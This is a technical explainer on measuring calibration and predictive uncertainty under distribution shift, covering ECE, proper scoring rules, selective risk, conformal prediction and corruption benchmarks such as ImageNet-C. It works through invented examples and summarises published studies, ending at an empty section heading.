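# Measuring how a model's uncertainty estimates degrade under distribution shift, alongside its accuracy

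## Predictive uncertainty, distribution shift and how each is measured

A machine-learning model can usually give a probability that its answer is right, called its confidence. For an image classifier, this is the highest probability it assigns to any class. For a language model, researchers can read the output probabilities, ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs, or ask the model to state its confidence. Predictive uncertainty is a broader term for anything in a model's output that indicates how likely its prediction is to be wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or calibrate a model and the data it later receives, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner.

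Accuracy tends to fall under distribution shift, but confidence may not fall with it, as an invented example shows. On 100 predictions from familiar data, a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 and 0.60 to the other 40. It gets 57 of the 60 (95%) and 24 of the 40 (60%) right, so its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, and its overall accuracy is 81%. On 100 predictions from shifted data, its confidence is unchanged, but it gets only 48 of the 60 (80%) and 20 of the 40 (50%) right, or 68% overall. We call this the overconfident model. A second model, the adjusted model, gives the same answers, but its confidence on the shifted data drops to 0.80 and 0.50, which matches its accuracy in each group.

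An accuracy score can't distinguish the overconfident model from the adjusted one. Suppose a user accepts every answer with confidence above 0.90 without checking it. With the overconfident model, the user accepts 60 answers, of which 12 are wrong, though the model's confidence implied only 3 errors. With the adjusted model, no answer exceeds 0.90, so the user checks everything, which is tedious but safe. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They argue that a success rate alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

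### Error bars are something else

Some evaluation reports do print an "uncertainty" next to the accuracy, and it is easy to take it for the thing at issue here. It isn't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a larger population of questions and gives the standard error of an accuracy s over n questions as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

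with a 95% confidence interval of s ± 1.96 × SE. For 68% on 100 questions the standard error is 4.7 percentage points and the interval runs from about 59% to 77%. Both models get the same interval, because the formula makes no use of their confidence at all. More questions would narrow it. More questions would do nothing to the gap between the overconfident model's 0.95 and the 80% it actually achieves.

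The error-bar formula assumes independent questions. When many questions are about the same passage, the true standard error can be far larger than the formula gives. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points, while the formula gave 0.44. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) rejects this kind of error bar altogether for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, which would include the 100 here. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, separate accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all potential questions similar to those in it. Error bars for either accuracy don't cover questions from a shifted distribution, since even the second is limited to similar questions.

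### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it as a condition on every confidence level p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

Of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, 80 should be right. No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. So evaluators sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, usually called bins, and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted mean of the gaps:

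ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of predictions in group k, N the total, accₖ the share correct in the group and confₖ its mean confidence. For the overconfident model the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. That equals the fall in accuracy from 81% to 68%, as it must when a calibrated model loses accuracy in every group and its confidence stays put. On familiar data ECE was 0, and for the adjusted model it is 0 after the shift.

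A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how predictions are grouped. Suppose 50 predictions at 0.95 are right 80% of the time and 50 at 0.55 are right 70% of the time. In separate bins, each group shows a gap of 0.15. In a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, but the method doesn't require that choice, and *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on a tool for inspecting such probabilities, warns that the number of bins and how they are drawn can change the result drastically. An ECE reported without its binning scheme is therefore hard to compare with other results.

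For language models, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes next-token calibration, which concerns the probabilities for the next word or word fragment, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether an answer to a question is right. Safety evaluations mostly need to measure semantic calibration.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties conventionally counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random ranking would give. In the example, AUROC falls from 0.77 on familiar data to 0.67 after the shift, and it falls by the same amount for both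 models. Lowering 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.50 fully corrected the calibration but did not change the ranking.

### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score takes each prediction on its own, with no groups. Its binary form concerns only whether the answer was right:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence and yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The multi-class form uses the whole set of predicted probabilities and sums over the classes:

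Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²,

with yᵢⱼ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If a model assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three classes and the class with 0.6 is the true one, the binary score is 0.16 and the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. Some papers also divide by the number of classes, among them Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. That would make it 0.087. With a thousand classes the convention changes the figure a thousandfold, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only after a look at the formula. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus the score (and one minus ECE), so that higher is better.

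Negative log-likelihood (NLL, also called log loss or cross-entropy) is the mean of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer at confidence 0.95, the penalty is 0.90 on the binary Brier score and 3.0 on NLL. At confidence 0.999, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the NLL penalty rises to 6.9. NLL has no upper limit, whereas the binary Brier score cannot exceed 1. Ovadia and colleagues list this as a drawback because NLL can over-emphasise extreme probabilities. It could equally be an advantage in a safety evaluation, where a confident error may be the event of interest.

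Both are proper scoring rules. The definition in Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, is that the expected penalty reaches its minimum when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones; the rule is strictly proper if nothing else reaches that minimum. For the binary Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance of being right is p and the model reports c, the expected penalty is

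p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, so the expression is minimised only when the model reports c = p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the score on average.

ECE has no such property. Imagine a constant model that gives the same 68 correct and 32 wrong answers after the shift and attaches 0.68 to every one. Its ECE is 0, a perfect score. Yet its confidence contains no information about which answers to check. Ovadia and colleagues make the point in general terms: a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated and uninformative. Here are all the cases together, with the Brier score and NLL in binary form:

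| Case | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 81% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.1245 | 0.388 |
| After the shift: overconfident model | 68% | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.2135 | 0.670 |
| After the shift: adjusted model | 68% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.1960 | 0.578 |
| After the shift: constant model | 68% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2176 | 0.627 |

Both proper scores put the adjusted model first among the shifted cases, but they rank the other two differently. The overconfident model narrowly beats the constant one on the Brier score, because its ranking is still informative, but loses on NLL because of those 12 errors at 0.95. Using a proper scoring rule therefore does not settle every comparison, though it does rule out the absurd result in which the constant model ties for best.

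The Brier score also splits into parts. With the predictions in groups that share one confidence value, the formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) is

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(confₖ − accₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) accₖ(1 − accₖ).

The left-hand sum is the calibration part. The right-hand sum, called refinement, is small when the groups are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it is closely related to discrimination. For the overconfident model, the two parts are 0.0175 and 0.196, which add up to a Brier score of 0.2135. On familiar data, they were 0 and 0.1245. Refinement therefore accounts for about four fifths of the 0.089 rise. Someone who saw only the Brier score might blame the model's confidence, even though most of the rise came from worse answers.

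Ferrer and Ramos, by contrast, argue that calibration metrics should play no part in judging a finished system, because a miscalibrated system can support better decisions than a calibrated one. They think developers should use these metrics only to find out whether a correction is needed. This seems right for choosing between two systems, and the table supports it. But the separate parts are useful for diagnosing why a system got worse under a shift.

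### Setting aside the doubtful answers

Many deployed systems act on confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. Selective risk is the error rate among the predictions the system keeps. With a threshold τ,

selective risk = (wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ τ) / (all answers with cᵢ ≥ τ),

and coverage is the share of predictions kept. Ovadia and colleagues plot the accuracy above each threshold, which is one minus this quantity.

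The results depend on how the evaluator sets the confidence threshold. If the evaluator keeps the most confident 60% of predictions, both the overconfident and the adjusted model have a selective risk of 20% after the shift, up from 5%, because this rule uses only the ranking of predictions by confidence. With a fixed threshold that keeps predictions above 0.90, the overconfident model still has a risk of 20% at 60% coverage, but none of the adjusted model's predictions are kept. An operator who chooses the threshold before the shift is using this second rule, so an evaluation that compares models only at equal coverage would miss the failure described at the start.

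None of these measures identifies the source of the uncertainty. Some uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, give the example of two patients with identical symptoms, one with flu and the other with allergies. No amount of further training data on symptoms will tell them apart. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from the limits of the model, such as too little data or the wrong kind of network. Devic and colleagues list uncertainty due to distribution shift as a separate type. A confidence of 0.50 can reflect any mixture of these three types. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes that the refinement part of a proper score includes the loss that even the best possible classifier would incur. A high refinement term after a shift may therefore mean that the model has got worse at the task or that the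 new cases, such as blurred photographs, are harder for any classifier.

### Kinds of shift

A fixed corruption is a change such as blur, noise or typing errors, applied by a rule that doesn't depend on the model under test. Fixed corruptions are useful because the evaluator already knows the right answers, can increase the strength step by step, and can give every model the same altered inputs. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of image distortion at five strengths each.

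Natural shifts arise without anyone designing them. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) collected a range of them, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides from laboratories with different staining protocols, and eye photographs taken in different places with different equipment. Such shifts tend to involve several changes at once. In their chest X-ray data, the scanner, the patient population and the share of patients with disease all change together, which is realistic but makes it hard to tell which change caused the degradation. They also caution that findings on synthetic corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts.

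With an adversarially chosen shift, someone selects the change because it harms the model under test, within stated limits. A simple method for images, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe, is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss).

The fast gradient sign method calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's loss, then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. Here ε is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for most people to notice. A random change of the same size may not increase the loss at all, so results on fixed corruptions, however many there are, don't limit how badly the model could do on changes chosen to harm it.

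A separate case is an input that belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Ovadia and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on pictures of house numbers. None of the ten classes is correct for these pictures, so there is no correct label with which to compute accuracy, ECE or the Brier score. Researchers can still examine the confidence itself, or the entropy −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability and highest when the network spreads it evenly. For a picture of a house number, the sensible output would be a probability of 0.1 for each class.

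### Two procedures for better confidence

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a trained model with a single number. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a number T before that step. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09; with T = 2 they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. To find T, the developer keeps the network's weights fixed and picks the value with the lowest NLL on labelled data held out from training. Dividing by a positive number never reorders the scores, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property. They also show that if the held-out set is so small that the model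 makes no errors on it, the fit drives T towards zero and pushes confidence up to 1. One remedy is to forbid values of T below 1. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, so the procedure does not adapt T to a later shift. The "temperature" setting that controls how varied a language model's text is uses the same arithmetic, but people choose its value by hand, without labelled data.

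A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default, each starting from different random weights and trained on the whole training set in a different random order. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other ensembles, made results worse in their experiments, perhaps because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The ensemble's probability for a class is the mean of the networks' probabilities. If three networks give a class 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble gives it 0.63, so disagreement among the networks lowers the ensemble's confidence even when each network is confident. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can change which class has the highest probability, and therefore the accuracy. Five networks need roughly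 five times the computation of one, both in training and for each prediction.

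## Why calibration error tends to rise when accuracy falls

A good objection to measuring calibration error under distribution shift is that calibration error tends to rise by arithmetic alone when accuracy falls, so it may add no information beyond accuracy.

The simplest case is a model that attaches the same confidence q to every answer. All its predictions fall into one bin, so if its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q|, which is q − a whenever accuracy is below confidence. For the Brier score, a share a of the answers is right and costs (1 − q)² each, while the rest cost q² each:

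Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q).

For any q above 0.5 the factor (1 − 2q) is negative, and the score gets worse in a straight line as accuracy falls. With q = 0.9:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Confidence is the same in all three rows. Anyone who knew q could have filled in the last two columns from the first.

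This derivation comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, who also give a more general version. They let confidence vary, but assume that its distribution on right answers (mean μ₁) and on wrong answers (mean μ₀) stays the same while accuracy changes. If the model is overconfident in every bin, then

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

Suppose mean confidence is μ₁ = 0.9 on correct answers and μ₀ = 0.7 on wrong ones. If these means stay fixed, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% raises ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. Mean confidence across all answers also drops, from 0.86 to 0.82, because more answers are wrong and wrong answers have lower confidence. A small drop in mean confidence after a shift is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence has adjusted to the harder data.

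However, the objection relies on a derivation that assumes confidence q stays fixed, so it can't establish whether confidence does stay fixed, which is what an evaluator wants to find out. If q falls to 0.7 along with accuracy, ECE is 0 and the Brier score is 0.21, instead of the 0.20 and 0.25 expected when confidence doesn't respond to the shift.

### Controlling for accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters for real language models. They compared eight pairs of model setups on five question sets of 198 to 2,841 questions, covering both factual recall and expert-level reasoning. Three pairs matched a small model with a large one from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The other five compared a model with itself, either with step-by-step reasoning on and off or at high and low effort. They measured confidence in three ways: asking the model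 for a number from 0 to 100, reading the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was right, and counting how many of ten runs gave the same answer as the first.

Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.670 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The further ahead a model was in accuracy, the better calibrated it tended to look. The correlation is strong but well short of −1, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain the differences in ECE.

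They then repeated each comparison, controlling for accuracy in three ways. The instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, a median of 78% of them. The distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's. If the stronger model's accuracy is a_A and the weaker model's is a_B, each right answer gets the weight a_B/a_A and each wrong one gets (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A). In the candidate-aligned comparison, both models judge the same pool of answers instead of each judging its own.

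The large and small Qwen2.5 models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated their confidence in words. The large model had an accuracy of 71.7% and an ECE of 0.206, while the small one had an accuracy of 41.4% and an ECE of 0.328. When the large model's results were reweighted to match the small model's accuracy, its ECE was 0.400, higher than the small model's. On the questions that the models got both right or both wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.276 and 0.270.

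Such reversals occurred in 265 of 720 comparisons. Some are probably noise, since only 122 persisted in at least 95% of resamples when Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times. For ECE, at least one of the controls reversed the ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of pair, question set and confidence method, but only 31 passed a stricter test that required the confidence intervals for both the raw and the controlled gap to exclude zero. For the Brier score, the counts were 84 and 45. The stricter counts seem more reliable, and they still cover at least a quarter of the combinations. Reversals were much rarer where the two accuracies differed by less than 10 points.

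Reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The invented model from the earlier example had an accuracy of 81% and an ECE of 0 on familiar data, but reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 68% raises its ECE to 0.105. This is a reason not to treat the reweighted figure as a model's own calibration when ranking two models. It still seems to be the right baseline for comparing a single model before and after a shift, because it is the ECE that would result if accuracy fell while confidence on right and wrong answers stayed the same.

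Applying the reweighting to distribution shift is an inference, since Yang and colleagues tested no shift. It works well on the example. After the shift, the overconfident model had an ECE of 0.13, of which the loss of accuracy alone would produce 0.105. The remaining 0.025 arises because 12 of the 32 errors now have a confidence of 0.95, whereas the reweighting predicts about 5. The adjusted model had an ECE of 0, far below the baseline, which was possible only because its confidence fell. Matching question by question would also work for blurred copies of the same photographs, but not for a new hospital with different patients.

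None of this makes the mechanical part harmless to a user who accepts confident answers unchecked.

### What accuracy and average confidence leave out

Suppose a third model, the scattered model, also has a confidence of 0.95 on 60 answers and 0.60 on 40 after the shift, but gets 41 of the 60 and 27 of the 40 right. Its accuracy is 68% and its mean confidence is 0.81, the same as for the overconfident model, but its AUROC is 0.50 rather than 0.67. A person who checks the 40 less confident answers will catch 13 of the scattered model's errors, compared with 20 of the overconfident model's, a difference that accuracy and mean confidence don't measure.

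Ranking measures detect this difference, but they ignore the absolute level of confidence. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, consider this a major flaw in a popular overall score, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all thresholds. But it is useful for diagnosis, because if a ranking measure gets worse after a shift, a uniform rise in confidence can't be the reason. AUROC is better for this purpose, since the area under the risk-coverage curve also grows when a model simply makes more errors.

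The Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and ranking, but some algebra separates them. The refinement part of the two-part split is itself a difference between two terms, which gives

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(accₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is the calibration term, usually called reliability in this version, even though lower is better. The sum after the minus sign is resolution, which is large when some groups are much more accurate than others. The final term is called uncertainty, but it depends only on accuracy, not on the confidence a model reports.

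| Case | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0 | 0.0294 | 0.1539 | 0.1245 |
| After the shift: overconfident model | 0.0175 | 0.0216 | 0.2176 | 0.2135 |
| After the shift: adjusted model | 0 | 0.0216 | 0.2176 | 0.1960 |
| After the shift: scattered model | 0.0449 | 0.0000 | 0.2176 | 0.2625 |

For the overconfident model, the Brier score rises by 0.089, and the uncertainty term accounts for 0.0637 of that, or 72%. The objection is therefore largely right about the raw Brier score, because an evaluator who reports only the total is mostly reporting accuracy again. But the three models have identical accuracy after the shift, and their total scores still range from 0.196 to 0.2625, entirely because of differences in reliability and resolution.

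The uncertainty term can also mislead in the other direction, because it shrinks as accuracy falls below 50%. It drops from its peak of 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.16 at 20%. A model can therefore lose accuracy on a very hard shift and still get a better Brier score.

### ECE rises from noise as well

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some ECE on a finite test, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance deviations in different bins never cancel. In a bin of n answers with a true accuracy of p, the observed accuracy misses p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. With 200 questions spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy near 90% in every bin will show an ECE of about 0.07. If its accuracy drops to around 60% and its confidence falls to match, its ECE will be about 0.11. With 2,841 questions, the two figures are about 0.02 and 0.03. ECE rises in both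 cases because p(1 − p) grows as accuracy approaches 50%.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but makes errors more likely to cancel within a bin. An evaluator can keep the bins and the number of questions the same before and after the shift. They can also estimate the ECE expected from chance by treating the model's confidences as true probabilities, randomly drawing a right or wrong outcome for each answer accordingly, computing ECE, and repeating this a few thousand times. Only ECE above that level is evidence of miscalibration. The total Brier score needs no bins and does not have this bias, but its reliability component has the same problem as ECE.

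### Corrections fitted on old data

Correcting a model's confidence in advance, for example with temperature scaling, assumes that old and new data come from the same distribution. When they don't, unlabeled new inputs may not be enough to fix the model's confidence.

Two new hospitals could send in indistinguishable scans, so that the model gives the same outputs for both. Of the answers given with 0.9 confidence, 90% might be right at one hospital but only 60% at the other, where doctors apply a different diagnostic standard. Any correction computed from the old data and the new scans would assign the same confidence at both hospitals, so it would be wrong for at least one. Only labels from the new hospitals could distinguish the two cases.

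Theorists have worked out this limit in most detail for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers and a stated rate, say 90%, at which such sets contain the right one. The basic procedure is short:

1. Hold back n questions with known answers, and score each one by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold, where α is the permitted miss rate. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score.
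3. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

The 90% guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the condition this requires, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new examples would not change their joint distribution. The model need not be accurate or calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over questions, so it can hold overall even if coverage is much lower for one kind of question.

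Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that no guarantee is possible for arbitrary new data. The two-hospital argument suggests that the same goes for temperature scaling, though the paper deals only with conformal sets. But coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the right answer, falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any single event. At a distance of 0.05, a 90% set still contains the right answer at least 85% of the time, while at 0.9 the bound guarantees nothing. Estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions, so an operator usually can't tell which case applies.

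Barber and colleagues tighten the bound by counting only changes in the scores, so a shift in features that the model ignores may cost very little. They also let the user give each old example i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1:

lost coverage ≤ Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of examples and the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. If data drift over time, giving older examples lower weights should make the bound smaller. On records of Australian electricity use, the standard method's coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the weighted method kept coverage near it. Choosing the weights still requires guessing which old examples resemble the new ones.

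### What reweighting needs

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the full guarantee under stricter assumptions. It weights each old score by how common that kind of input is in the new data relative to the old. If 80% of the old scans came from scanner A and 20% from scanner B, and the new scans are split evenly, scans from A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and scans from B get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

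This works only if the same input still has the same chance of each right answer, an assumption called covariate shift. A new diagnostic standard would violate it. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds the condition that every kind of new input must have had some chance of appearing in the old data. Scans from a third scanner would fail this condition because there would be no old examples to weight. Finally, someone has to know the ratio or estimate it well. Large ratios cause problems even when all these conditions hold. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one kind of input becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. A bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

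The ratio is very hard to estimate for text because there are so many possible prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tried a workaround on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They fitted the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, using 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open models, including the older Llama-2 series. With a 90% target and no reweighting, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Their method turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, trains a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones, and derives the weights from the classifier's output. They also had to limit the weight on the new question itself, because an extreme weight makes the set include every possible answer, which is valid but uninformative.

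Median coverage rose for all 16 models, with the biggest gains where the standard method had done worst, but the answer sets became somewhat larger. The recovery was partial, which is consistent with the paper's theorem, since the guaranteed rate is still 90% minus a term for the remaining difference in scores. The method also needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers.

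Such weighting cannot correct for information that the numerical representation leaves out. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates two sources of omission: facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and information in the text that the model's representation loses. The paper bounds the resulting error in an estimate of performance on new data. The bound grows with how well the omitted variables predict the model's loss and with how much of the shift they explain. Neither quantity can be estimated from the observed data alone, so the user has to choose plausible values by comparing the omitted variables with available ones.

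A conformal guarantee can fail even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and the quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, at a temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit precision. With thresholds fitted in that configuration, coverage was 0.902 against a target of 0.90. With thresholds from the other eleven configurations, it averaged 0.639, and fell to 0.508 for the worst choice. The drop was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where coverage went from 0.912 to an average of 0.827.

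The raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the temperature-scaling example show how temperature can do this. At a temperature of 2, a rule that includes every answer with a probability above 0.15 returns all three. At 0.5, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the same rule returns only the first. Accuracy does not change, but the set now leaves out the right answer whenever it is one of the other two. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target in nearly every case by fitting a threshold for each configuration and always using the largest, which again meant larger answer sets.

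## Experiments with fixed corruptions

The overconfident model and the adjusted model in the earlier example are hypothetical. To find out which one real networks resemble, researchers need shifted data with known answers. The easiest way to get it is to blur or darken the images in a labelled test set, or add artificial snow to them.

### How the benchmark works

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard tool for these experiments. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which are sorted into a thousand classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (such as the grain of a picture taken in low light), blur (from a moving or unfocused camera), weather (snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight) and digital faults (such as pixelation and heavy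 JPEG compression). Each kind has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted copies of the test set. CIFAR-10 has a similar version.

The program that corrupts the images needs no access to the network under test. For a classifier f, a set of corruptions C, images x and true labels y, the benchmark measures

E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the share of right answers averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial tests instead measure the minimum of P( f(x + δ) = y ) over all changes δ within a small budget.

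Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, since a network that has seen them would look more robust than it is. For tuning they supply four other kinds, among them spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens. To score a network on a corruption c, they add up its error rates E(s, c) over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

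CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The division keeps hard corruptions such as fog from dominating the average over all 15. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that has long been a standard classifier, scores 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet. The formula uses only error rates, so the overconfident model and the adjusted model would get the same score.

### The comparison of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues extended these tests to measure confidence. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet on corrupted images, in 80 settings for each dataset, and reported ECE and proper scores alongside accuracy at every severity. They argued that uncertainty estimates are most worth testing under shift, because a correction that looks good on familiar data can fail after even a mild shift.

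The experiments compared seven methods of estimating confidence with residual networks, which had 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The plain method takes the highest softmax probability. Temperature scaling corrects that probability with a temperature T fitted on clean validation images. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during both training and prediction, and averages the probabilities over 128 prediction runs. Deep ensembles combine the predictions of ten networks. Stochastic variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, then averages predictions over draws from those distributions. Two variants that need less computation apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

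The study's appendix gives quartiles of ECE over all corrupted versions of each dataset. Here are the medians and 75th percentiles for four of the methods. Criteo is a dataset of advertising records, described below.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 75th | ImageNet median | ImageNet 75th | Criteo median | Criteo 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
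| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

For the plain network on CIFAR-10, ECE was above 0.127 in half of the settings and above 0.288 in a quarter. For every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased.

Temperature scaling can't change a network's accuracy, but it cuts the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.6. This is good evidence that calibration error doesn't only restate accuracy.

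Temperature scaling becomes less effective as corruption increases, however. At the 25th percentile of CIFAR-10 results, its ECE was 0.022, lower than the ensembles' 0.031, but at the 75th percentile it was 0.180 against their 0.110. On ImageNet, the temperature-scaled network ended up closer to the unscaled network than to the ensemble. A developer who checked only clean or lightly corrupted images could easily have picked temperature scaling as the better option, especially since it needs far less compute.

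Ensembles also had the highest accuracy under corruption, which must explain part of their advantage in ECE. Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, and at medium and high severities these were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. They also tested ensembles of up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the gain.

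Dropout is a reminder not to go by ECE alone. Its median on CIFAR-10 is slightly lower than the ensembles', but its median Brier score is worse, at 0.349 against 0.299. On ImageNet, dropout more than halved the plain network's median ECE while its median Brier score came out worse than the plain network's, at 0.754 against 0.733. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its predictions as a whole were poorer. (These Brier scores must be sums over the classes, although the paper's formula divides by the number of classes. With a thousand classes, a score divided in that way could not exceed 0.002.)

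### Digits, advertisements, text and bacteria

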